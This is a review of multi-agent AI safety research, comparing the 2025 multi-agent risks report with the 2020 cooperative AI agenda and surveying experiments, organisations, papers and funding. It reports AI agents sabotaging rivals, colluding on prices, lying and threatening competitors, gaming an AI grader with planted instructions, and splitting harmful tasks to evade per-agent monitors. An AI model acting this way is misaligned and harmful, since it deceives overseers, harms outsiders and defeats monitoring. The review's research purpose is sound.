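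## From cooperation to risk: the 2025 report compared with the 2020 agenda

Dafoe and colleagues organised the 2020 agenda around the abilities that agents need to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which Hammond and 43 co-authors wrote and the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025, is organised around the ways groups of agents can cause harm. It classifies failures like the collapse of a simulated fishery, where the agents may have misjudged the stock, distrusted one another or tried to outdo one another.

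### Three failure modes

The classification depends on whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal, meaning they rank every outcome identically, fail to work together. Two lorries from one firm that need to avoid blocking each other have the same goal, but two booking systems competing for the last slot at the port on behalf of different firms do not.

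Conflict occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals miss an outcome that would make at least one of them better off and none worse off. The term therefore includes cases without fighting, such as when both haulage firms grab spare slots, or when AI assistants reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that their users can choose later.

Collusion is undesirable cooperation, usually because it harms outsiders. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, many of which adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017 onwards. Adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Agents with identical goals can also collude, for example if one model checks another's work and covers up the other's mistakes.

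Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, but conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents can pursue selfish or harmful goals more effectively.

### Seven risk factors

The failure modes describe what goes wrong, and the risk factors describe how it comes about.

| Risk factor | How it causes harm | Example |
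|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't, and may gain by hiding them | The owner of a good used car can't convince a buyer that it is good, so there is no sale |
| Network effects | Errors spread through connections, and similar agents fail together | In one experiment, a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents |
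| Selection pressures | Training and users' choices favour agents with harmful traits | Developers who reward agents for beating rivals may end up with spiteful or deceptive ones |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to one another set off runaway loops | Two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make threats they can't take back | The Soviet Union developed an automated system to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated |
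| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Separate tools for planning research, predicting molecules' properties and making chemicals could together design dangerous compounds |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers combine several agents, or exploit the links between them | Claude 3 Opus and a Llama 2 model with its safeguards bypassed produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts together, and in under 3% alone |

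The factors overlap, and one event can involve several. Emergent agency was the most speculative factor and the only one for which Hammond and colleagues had no case study. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is now a candidate for one.

### The report's own experiments

Hammond and colleagues ran small experiments where they found no suitable real event or published result. In one, two cars on a two-lane road had to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. A separate GPT-3.5 model drove each car, using descriptions of the scene from GPT-4 Vision. One model had extra training on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The cars blocked the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 when the models had no extra training.

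Training the models on opposite rules almost guaranteed the large gap between them. The result illustrates incompatible conventions better than it shows how often they would cause accidents. Hammond and colleagues note that the experiment left out the complex sensors and continuous steering of real cars.

Another experiment tested how errors build up. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers, and a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 answered the questions after each rewrite. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A steady loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers per rewrite would produce this drop (0.96 × 0.94⁸ ≈ 0.59), so an error rate that looks tolerable in one step can cause large losses over a long chain.

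It is less clear that this is a multi-agent risk. Hammond and colleagues meant to exclude risks that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system, and one model rewriting its own article eight times would presumably lose facts too.

In the third experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on 120 invented documents that mentioned how to trick language models with planted instructions. They then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score on a scale from 0 to 10. When told that another language model would score the reviews, it tried the trick in about 4% of cases and obtained a score of 1,000. It never tried the trick when told that the scorer was human.

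### What changed from 2020

| Subject | 2020 agenda | 2025 report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | One of four main capabilities | A risk factor, with proposals to limit agents' power to commit | Carried over |
| Private information | Part of understanding and communication | A risk factor | Carried over |
| Collusion | A short part of the section on downsides | One of three failure modes | Moved to the centre |
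| Network effects | Not a topic | A risk factor | New |
| Selection pressures | A remark that competition between groups may teach coercion along with cooperation | A risk factor | New, apart from the remark |
| Destabilising dynamics | Not a topic | A risk factor | New |
| Emergent agency | A brief mention of patterns that emerge in large populations | A risk factor | New as a danger |
| Security | Cryptography and trusted hardware as aids to cooperation | Attacks by and on groups of agents | New as a danger |
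| AI tools that help people cooperate | A central goal, with examples such as translation | Brief mentions of mediation and platforms for citizens' input | Receded |

Institutions, the fourth capability in the 2020 agenda, appear among the remedies in the 2025 report, as norms, agent identifiers and liability rules. They have no heading of their own among the risks.

Collusion is hard to place in the 2020 agenda because Dafoe and colleagues defined their field by the joint welfare of those who cooperate. A successful cartel improves its members' welfare, so they had to treat collusion as a side effect. Hammond and colleagues first ask whether the cooperation is desirable, so they could call collusion a failure from the start. They also had a reason specific to AI safety, since many plans for controlling powerful models rely on one model to check another and fail if the two collude.

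Because of the change of focus, the 2025 report almost entirely neglects the benefits of multi-agent systems, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the 2020 aim survives, since the report still counts a missed bargain between two AI agents as a conflict. But its classification does not cover the loss when two people fail to reach a deal that an AI translator or mediator could have made possible.

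### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) is a good test of the classification because its experiments cover all three failure modes. In the best-known experiment, three copies of a Claude model had instructions to convert the same Python program, each into a different language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran 120 such episodes for each model it tested.

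All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked out the others or the conflict never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. The Mythos models were more capable, but they often locked out their rivals before making peace.

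Some Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which programming language performed best. The Rust agent looked for tests that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losers then gave up their own assignments.

This looks like conflict, but Hammond and colleagues' definition gives odd results here. Suppose each agent cares only about its assigned language. If the Rust agent locks out the others and finishes the job, the result isn't a conflict under that definition, because no other outcome would help the losers without hurting the winner. Yet a truce in which all three stop work is a conflict, because finishing any of the conversions would help one agent and hurt none. If the agents instead share an owner who mainly wants a working program, sabotage is plainly a failure, but it is closer to miscoordination caused by contradictory instructions.

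The risk factors are more useful here. The fighting began because agents lacked information, and they could sometimes stop it once they realised the others simply had different orders. The tournament worked as a commitment device, and the sabotage was a security problem.

### Markets, queues and committees

Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, with each agent trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

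A public price list can be enough to keep prices high. Suppose three sellers pay 10 per item and 30 customers buy from whoever is cheapest, dividing equally if prices match. At a price of 16, each seller earns 10 × 6 = 60 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 15 gets every customer and earns 150, but if the others respond by selling at cost, it earns nothing afterwards. If all three keep the price at 16, each earns 180 over three rounds, so matching prices is more profitable if the game lasts at least three rounds.

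Anthropic stressed another cause, the tendency of copies of a model to make the same choices. Using a variety of models would reduce this similarity but leave the incentive in place. Anthropic did not report how far prices rose.

The tendency to act alike was clearer in other experiments. In a game-building project, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their code branch. When agents shared a job queue of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Hammond and colleagues had listed similarity between agents as one of several network effects, but these results suggest it deserves more prominence.

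Anthropic's test of shared decisions casts doubt on the idea that communication largely solves miscoordination. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in a hiring decision. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that favoured the right one. With most models, groups chose correctly in only 17–36% of episodes, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The agents could talk freely, but they failed to share or give enough weight to what only one of them knew. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, which supports the expectation that this kind of failure will become less common as models improve.

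Anthropic cautioned that how agents will interact at scale remains very uncertain. It expects agents in the real world to behave less uniformly, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It also called its results early evidence and did not regard the failures as permanent.

### Whether a taxonomy is a result

A list of risks is arguably not a research finding. The 2025 report doesn't estimate how likely or severe each risk is, and Hammond and colleagues said that doing so would require new evaluation methods. Almost any incident will also fit at least one of its seven overlapping factors, and the categories are easy to redraw. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, called the 2025 scheme a simple categorisation and produced another taxonomy, which generalised many of its risks and added new ones.

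The classification is still useful because a remedy for one failure can cause another. Anthropic suggested that a central forum where agents could agree on rules might prevent flooded queues, but a private channel helped its sellers fix prices. Anderson similarly uses the three failure modes to argue that teaching agents to defer to a group may encourage collusion, while training them to compete may encourage conflict. Anderson works for the foundation that published the taxonomy, so this is limited evidence that outsiders find it useful.

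The report also listed research directions, several of which have since produced results. In early 2025, Hammond et al. saw no real transfer of opponent shaping to language-model agents. Later that year, Piche et al. and Garcia Segura et al. demonstrated opponent shaping in small language models. On commitment, Tewolde et al. showed that language models could design and use enforceable contracts.

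Research on network effects has also progressed. Vaid found that cheating spread easily between agents, whereas Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues found the spread of misaligned ideas easy to mitigate for now. Anderson suggests that realistic spread may be hard to simulate.

On security, Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors that watch each agent separately fail when an attacker divides a harmful task among several agents. A hacking group had already done this outside the laboratory, according to a November 2025 disclosure by Anthropic, using Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces and having other copies carry them out.

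The evidence on selection pressures comes from the training of Claude, a commercial model. Anderson describes how Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed that training from Opus 4.8.

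On emergent agency, Anderson cites Shen and colleagues' finding that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. This difference in behaviour doesn't show that the organisations had goals of their own. Progress on destabilising dynamics is harder to find.

AI companies have been slow to adopt the report's most basic recommendation, to test agents together as well as alone. Anderson looked for such tests in system cards, the documents companies publish about a model's abilities and safety, and as of August 2026 had found only Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests of group abilities for Claude Opus 5.

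## The organisations founded to do this work

Most of the research described so far came from universities and AI companies that also work on many other things. Only a handful of organisations specialise in it. The Cooperative AI agenda led to a dedicated charity within months. ARCHES did not lead to one, and its two authors later pursued different work.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

In May 2021 Dafoe and five co-authors announced the Cooperative AI Foundation in a commentary in *Nature*. According to the foundation, a Swiss non-profit, the Center on Emerging Risk Research, had committed $15 million. The donor later became Polaris Ventures and is now Macroscopic Ventures.

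Dafoe chaired the founding board. The other trustees were the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Ruairi Donnelly of the donor organisation. Amodei resigned in March 2025, and Hadfield took over as chair in May. Jesse Clifton and Thore Graepel, who had helped write the 2020 agendas, joined the board later that year.

The Charity Commission's *Financial history* shows no endowment income for 2022 to 2024, although people sometimes call the $15 million an endowment. The donor pays in yearly instalments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) records $3.0 million from the donor in 2024, as part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. The accounts do not show how this commitment relates to the original $15 million.

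| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £2.42 million | £1.97 million | £2.37 million |
| Spending | £0.09 million | £2.35 million | £1.73 million |
| Of which grants and fellowships | None | £1.81 million | £1.03 million |
| Average number of employees | 3 | 5 | 6 |

These figures may leave out the foundation's two earliest grants, which started in 2021. By late 2025 its website listed 11 staff.

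### More money than suitable proposals

*Grants Awarded by the Cooperative AI Foundation* (2024) describes 12 grants totalling roughly $3.1 million. Most went to well-known universities, and several supported people whose work appears in earlier sections. For example, Jakob Foerster's laboratory at Oxford received £166,370, and Ariel Procaccia at Harvard received $233,264 to study how to combine the preferences of a group.

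In 2024 the foundation struggled to find enough work to fund. It had expected to award up to £1.57 million, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023). It approved three of about 350 applications, for a total of £657,000, about 42% of that maximum.

The foundation explained why in *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*. A large majority of the proposals were outside its scope, and many of the rest did not match its priorities. It blamed itself for describing cooperative AI too broadly. It funded no proposal without conditions or revisions, and several applicants it had encouraged to reapply never did. Reviewing the proposals also left staff less time for other activities.

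For 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation published a list of specific research areas and asked applicants for a short outline before a full proposal. It also introduced grants of up to £100,000 for early-career researchers. *Recent Grants Awarded by the Cooperative AI Foundation* (2025) lists five more grants and mentions another four. Some of the five date from 2024, so the list doesn't show how much the changes helped.

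The foundation had less trouble finding doctoral students. It received 150 applications for its first PhD fellowships and judged 30% of them relevant and of high quality, which is about 45 people for 16 places. Half of those chosen received full funding. For 2026 it chose 14 fellows from 240 applicants. They include Akash Agrawal, who worked on the multi-agent off-switch game, and Shashank Reddy Chirra, who worked on coordination between unfamiliar language models. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports a 35% rise in applications, but the figure of 150 in the accounts implies a 60% rise.

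The foundation also runs an annual summer school, which had about 50 participants in 2023, 46 in 2024, more than 65 in 2025 and 45 in 2026. These numbers are a poor measure of interest because the foundation decides how many people to admit. Its Melting Pot contest drew 672 submissions, and its Concordia contest drew 878.

### What an outsider can check

The funding is the easiest part to verify. For instance, the grant list shows $347,424 for the University of Michigan, and the audited accounts record a payment of £276,001, which matches at the exchange rate of the time. The contests also led to published papers, which sometimes report less favourable results than the foundation's summary. The foundation reported that 15 Concordia entries beat its best comparison agent, while Smith and colleagues later found that only five did significantly better than a simple comparison agent. The two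 figures may come from different stages of the contest.

Effects on the field are much harder to check. Tilli (2025), the foundation's associate director for research and grants, acknowledged in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that the report had to focus on activities because research takes years to have an impact. The foundation's evidence includes a survey in which 74% of summer school participants said they felt more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. Having just spent four days on the subject may have influenced their answers, and fewer may go on to pursue such a career. The foundation also says that later drafts of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers included most of its additions on multi-agent risks.

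It is even harder to know what would have happened without the grants, because Foerster and Procaccia were already working on related problems. The clearest effect is probably that the Oxford grant paid for the laboratory's first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt, who then co-wrote the paper on the opponent-shaping method M-FOS.

The field is also so small that the people best able to assess the foundation's grants are often those who receive them. Three of the foundation's seven advisers, Conitzer, Foerster and Natasha Jaques, have led projects that it funded. They may have become advisers afterwards, and the 2024 accounts report no transactions with related parties.

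In 2026 the foundation advertised for its first chief executive. It wrote in the advert, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), that AI agents were entering society much sooner than expected and that even its understanding of cooperative AI might need to change. Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker, from the UK AI Security Institute, would start in October.

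### A laboratory for game theory

The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant was $500,000 for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University, covering 2021 to 2025. According to the foundation's *Announcements*, the Center on Emerging Risk Research was to provide another $3 million of the lab's initial funding directly. Vincent Conitzer moved from Duke University to lead the lab.

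Conitzer and Oesterheld described the laboratory's approach in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023). Game theorists usually have people or firms in mind, but AI agents differ from both because their owners can copy them, let others read their code, or choose their goals. In a 2023 talk, Conitzer said the laboratory studied "tragedies of algorithmic interaction" and how these differences might help to avoid them.

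One line of work concerns simulating other agents. Suppose Firm A runs a copy of Firm B's agent to see whether it would honour a deal. If the agent can't tell the simulation from the actual deal, it can't behave well only in the simulation. This uses the uncertainty described in direction 20 of ARCHES, although the laboratory's researchers came to the idea through game theory. Other lines of work include program equilibrium and safe Pareto improvements.

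FOCAL has changed its mission less than most of the other organisations and has kept publishing since the foundation's grant ended. Emanuel Tewolde, a doctoral student there, led the 2026 comparison of contracts, mediators and other devices that support cooperation.

### The authors of ARCHES

Critch co-founded a company, Encultured AI, whose first plan was to make a video game. The founders hoped researchers inside and outside the company would eventually use the game to test AI safety methods. A game with many human and AI players would have suited several of the multi/multi directions.

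The company later moved into healthcare. Encultured's *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* lists services with names such as HealthcareAgents and BayesMed. Critch defended this choice in a 2024 essay, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He argued that even if people never suddenly lose control of AI, an automated economy might gradually stop meeting their needs, as in the story of the production web. He thought industries devoted to human wellbeing could help prevent this, since healthcare is pointless without people to care for.

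This connects the company to direction 29, on stable arrangements that keep a place for humans. But Critch's own idea of robust agent-agnostic processes suggests that one company's choices may hardly affect the wider economy. A healthcare firm can also succeed without learning anything about how AI systems interact.

Critch has kept a research position at Berkeley, at about one day a week since 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Andrew Critch*, which reproduces Critch's own website as of April 2026. The research includes joint-ownership protocols for AI systems, which are similar to the shared control in direction 25.

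Krueger stayed in academic research, first at the University of Cambridge and then at the University of Montreal. Apart from *Gradual Disempowerment*, much of this work concerned how single models fail, for example by pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations. Krueger also joined the team that became the UK's AI Safety Institute, and later founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns to end the race to build superintelligence. The campaign is a political response to the competition described in ARCHES, which had mostly proposed technical research.

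### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk was founded in 2013 under a different name and took up this work later. It remained interested in conflict between AI systems after 2020 and helped fund the 2026 experiments on surrogate goals. Clifton, who wrote its agenda, now works at Macroscopic Ventures.

The Center has also begun to study what might make a model inclined to harm others, the last of the five causes of conflict on its list. In 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation gave it £74,344 for a project by Mia Taylor on goals that depend on how others fare, such as spite. Taylor planned to test whether a model is more likely to acquire a goal during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contained more behaviour that fits the goal. For example, a model trained on many stories of revenge might become spiteful during reinforcement learning that would only have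 made another model a tougher bargainer.

### Neighbouring groups

Jan Kulveit founded the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague in 2022 to study systems of many people and AI agents. Kulveit was the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. The group also worked on a 2025 study by Walter Laurito and colleagues, which found that language models tend to prefer descriptions written by other language models, for instance when choosing between products. If agents made many purchasing decisions, this bias could disadvantage people who write their own descriptions.

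The Collective Intelligence Project began with the multi/single case, in which many people share one AI system. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded it to give the public more influence over technology, and then worked with Anthropic on the constitution drawn from public input. In April 2023 it held a workshop with the Cooperative AI Foundation on AI for institutions. About 25 people attended, and the organisers published proposals for further projects. The Collective Intelligence Project has since run regular surveys of public attitudes to AI in dozens of countries.

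Softmax, a company that Emmett Shear and two co-founders announced in 2025, is closest to the older research on simulated agents. Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, argues that alignment should develop among the members of a group, as it does among the cells of a body. The company trains agents together in shared game worlds. But members of a group can become loyal to one another without caring about outsiders, so this approach risks the exclusion that Dafoe and colleagues described.

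### Survival and demand

| Organisation | Original aim | Main change | Latest clear activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Support research on cooperation | More work on multi-agent risks | September 2026 |
| FOCAL | Game theory for advanced AI agents | Little | 2026 |
| Encultured AI | A video game for testing AI | Moved to healthcare | April 2026 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Prevent conflict that causes great suffering | Added research on spite | 2026 |
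| Alignment of Complex Systems | Study groups of people and AI agents | More work on society as a whole | 2025 |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Give the public a say over technology | Regular international surveys | 2025 |
| Softmax | Develop alignment within groups of agents | Little | 2025 |

These organisations have lasted fairly well, but the best documented, the Cooperative AI Foundation, is still small. It grew from three employees to 11 listed staff in about three years. The UK AI Security Institute, which has a much wider remit, grew from dozens of staff to hundreds in two years.

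Their record suggests considerable interest in the subject but a shortage of projects ready for funding. At the end of 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation held £2.7 million in reserve, about 18 times the minimum it had set itself. It could have supported more research that year if it had found proposals it liked. A funder with lower standards or a clearer call for proposals might have found more to fund, so the foundation was partly responsible for the shortage. The strong field of fellowship applicants suggests that the shortage could ease as students finish their training.

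There is less evidence that many people want to pay for the work. A charity's survival is weak evidence of demand, because one committed donor can keep it going for years. Donations made up nearly all of the foundation's income in 2024, and in 2026 it advertised for a chief executive who would find a wider range of funders. It has since brought in partners for a joint fund, announced in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. Encultured AI sells healthcare services rather than tests of how agents interact.

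## How much of AI safety research and money went to multi-agent problems

The Cooperative AI Foundation's trouble finding projects suggests that the field is small, as do counts of papers and staff. Only about 2% of AI safety papers at the largest machine-learning conferences are about multi-agent safety, though a broad definition could raise the figure to around 8%. Staffing estimates also come to about 2%. The share of funding is harder to estimate because it depends heavily on whether one British programme counts as safety research.

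### Papers at the main conferences

The largest count covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, from 2019 to 2026 (without NeurIPS 2026). A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified all 55,794 accepted papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each of the 2,328 safety papers a single topic.

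| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Eight other topics | 114 | 4.9% |

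There were nearly 15 papers on interpretability, which studies the inner workings of models, for each one on multi-agent safety.

About nine in ten of the safety papers in these totals date from 2024 or later. The conferences accepted 26 safety papers in 2020, 101 in 2023 and 999 in 2026. From 2020 to 2023 they accepted only 206, of which about four would be on multi-agent safety if the topic had its average share in those years. Almost every safety topic was small at these conferences for the first few years after the 2020 agendas.

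### Papers from AI companies

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They went through the companies' websites by hand and searched for preprints with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the best fit among 11 categories, which drew partly on ARCHES. They put 31 papers in human feedback, 19 in interpretability and none in multi-agent safety.

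This is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. Suppose 1.9% of company safety papers were about multi-agent safety, the same share as at the conferences. The chance of finding none among 80 would still be

0.9807⁸⁰ ≈ 0.21,

or about one in five. Delaney and colleagues also left out papers about how agents interact in general, and noted that DeepMind had published several. *Melting Pot 2.0* was one of them. DeepMind's study of broken agreements in Diplomacy appeared in the same period and did not add to the multi-agent total either.

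A new count would be above zero. Besides its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic published *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), in which Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams of agents with different roles. On every task, the teams did better commercially and worse ethically.

In one task, a regional bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. On scales from 0 to 1, a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, because it refused to target the most profitable customers and proposed financial health programmes instead. A team of Opus 4.1 agents scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. The team planned to pick out customers in low-income areas and offer them loans that refinanced automatically. Agents with narrow roles tended to do their own part without considering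 the whole problem, and some ignored emails from other agents that raised ethical concerns. The gap between the single agent and the team was much smaller with Opus 4.5.

Google DeepMind has published several papers since the count, including the one on virtual agent economies. Another, "Distributional AGI Safety", considers how very capable AI might emerge from a network of specialised systems instead of a single one. A third, "AI Agent Traps", covers the weaknesses of agents in hostile environments. OpenAI seems to have published less. Most of its 2025 papers listed in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* concern single models, and outside investigators wrote the METR account of what its agents did in July 2026.

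### How definitions change the figure

The conference count probably misses much of the work that the 2020 agendas asked for. Each safety paper gets only one topic, so a paper on combining the preferences of many raters may count as alignment training. General research on cooperation may not count as safety. For example, Other-play and Melting Pot both appeared at ICML, but a model given only the title and abstract could easily label them general capabilities. The count also leaves out AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems, and all reports and preprints, such as the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues.

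The table shows how much these choices could matter. The first row is the actual count, and the other two add assumptions.

| What counts as multi-agent | Multi-agent papers | All safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers labelled multi-agent safety | 45 | 2,328 | 1.9% |
| Also one in ten alignment-training papers | 91 | 2,328 | 3.9% |
| Also 100 cooperation papers from outside the safety class | 191 | 2,428 | 7.9% |

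Both assumptions are guesses. One hundred cooperation papers would be less than 0.2% of the papers outside the safety class, so the true number could well be higher.

A count of the links in Arb Research's review gives a similar range. The review organises about 800 links to safety work, mostly from 2025, including blog posts as well as papers. Its "multi-agent first" section has 62 of them, or about 8%, but that section also covers broader topics, such as whose values AI should follow and how AI might respect a social contract. The two parts about aligning several AI systems with one another have 24 links, or 3%. A few papers appear more than once.

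A reasonable estimate of the share is therefore about 2% to 8%. The higher figure fits the 2020 agendas as a whole, because they also covered shared control, norms and institutions. For interactions between AI systems alone, 2% to 3% is closer. Even that could be too high if some of the 45 conference papers use several agents only to make one system safer.

A low conference count doesn't always mean that few people work on a topic. Control, which aims to get useful work safely from models that may be misaligned, had only nine conference papers in eight years, but Arb Research listed 22 pieces of work on it in 2025 alone. Counts based on citations can miss relevant work too. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 papers, built by starting with about 350 papers, collecting others that cited at least three of them, and having Claude pick out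 those that were clearly about AI safety. A paper on contracts between agents that mostly cites economists could easily be left out.

### How many people work on it

Arb Research also estimated how many full-time staff, or the equivalent in part-time staff, worked on most topics in 2025.

| Topic | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Improving models by adjusting their outputs in training | More than 500 |
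| Testing what models can do | 100 or more |
| Monitoring concepts inside models | 50–100 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | 10 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | 10–15 |
| Four other multi-agent topics combined | 20–40 |

The review's estimates for multi-agent topics add up to between 40 and 65 people. Its estimates for all topics add up to roughly 1,600 to 3,400, so about 2% of the people work on multi-agent topics. The share could be anywhere from 1% to 4%, depending on where the true totals fall within those ranges.

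These figures are rough. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and gave no staff estimate for some topics. It also counted some people more than once. Lewis Hammond, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, for instance, appear under both theory and tools, so the number of people in multi-agent work may be well below 40. The figure of more than 500 includes company staff who train models to be useful as well as safe. Without them, the multi-agent share would rise to between 2% and 4%.

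### The joint funding call

On 11 June 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA announced a call for research on multi-agent safety worth up to $10 million, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. That is about three times the total of the 12 grants on the foundation's 2024 list. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) names four priorities:

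- realistic environments for testing groups of agents
- the science of how agent networks gain abilities or fail
- tools for identity, reputation and commitment
- ways to monitor and control large numbers of agents in use

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* invites applications for up to $300,000, or for between $300,000 and $1 million, to cover one or two years. The full $10 million would pay for ten projects at $1 million each or 33 at $300,000 each. Companies can take part but can't lead a project, and applicants have to explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. The call lists ARCHES, Clifton's agenda and the Cooperative AI agenda among the earlier work it builds on. This is some evidence that the 2020 documents still matter to funders, although one of those funders grew out of the Cooperative AI agenda.

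At $200,000 a year per researcher, $10 million would employ 25 people for two years. That would increase the field's estimated staff by roughly half, but the same sum would make little difference to interpretability.

The funders planned to announce the winners in autumn 2026, but appear not to have published a list by early December.

### Other funds

Other funds show that $10 million is a lot for a single safety topic.

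| Fund | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint call (2026) | Up to $10 million | Multi-agent safety |
| AI Safety Fund (since late 2023) | More than $10 million | Several kinds of safety research |
| Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety research (2025) | $40 million | 21 research areas |
| ARIA's Scaling Trust | Nearly £50 million | Secure agreements between agents |

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the dominant charitable funder of AI safety. Of the conference safety papers, 120 credit it, compared with 10 for the next charity. If it had divided its $40 million equally, each area would have received about $1.9 million.

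The AI Safety Fund supports a wider range of work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a University of Toronto project on how punishment regulates groups of language-model agents. Other grants it lists fund tests of whether AI can help with hacking or carry out tasks that could cause large-scale harm.

ARIA's programme is the hardest to classify. It is larger than the other three funds in the table and concerns trust between agents, but its methods come mainly from computer security. If all of it counts as multi-agent safety, money for the subject has been much less scarce than papers or staff. Without it, the joint call is the largest fund in the table devoted to the subject.

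Support for students, by contrast, has fallen. The first Cooperative AI PhD fellowships fully funded half of the chosen students. For 2027, the Cooperative AI Foundation will no longer pay tuition or living costs, according to its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*. Fellows will get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and small equipment grants. Students without other funding will find it harder to enter the field.

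### Critch's forecasts of neglect

In November 2020 Critch scored ten research areas from 0 to 10, with 10 being the most neglected, for 2015 and 2020, and forecast their scores for 2030. Critch called the scores entirely subjective and gave no formula, so evidence from 2026 can test their direction better than their exact values. The table shows six of the ten areas.

| Area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 forecast | Evidence so far |
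|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 | Supports the forecast |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 | Supports the forecast |
| Agent foundations | 9 | 8 | 7 | Supports the forecast |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 | Probably supports it |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 | Too little to judge |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Mixed |

Critch's predictions were most accurate for research on single AI systems. Interpretability is now the largest safety topic at the conferences, and Critch had expected companies to work on it because it would help them develop products. Preference learning, which includes training models on human feedback, was the largest category in the companies' own safety research. Agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they decide, stayed small, with 27 conference papers.

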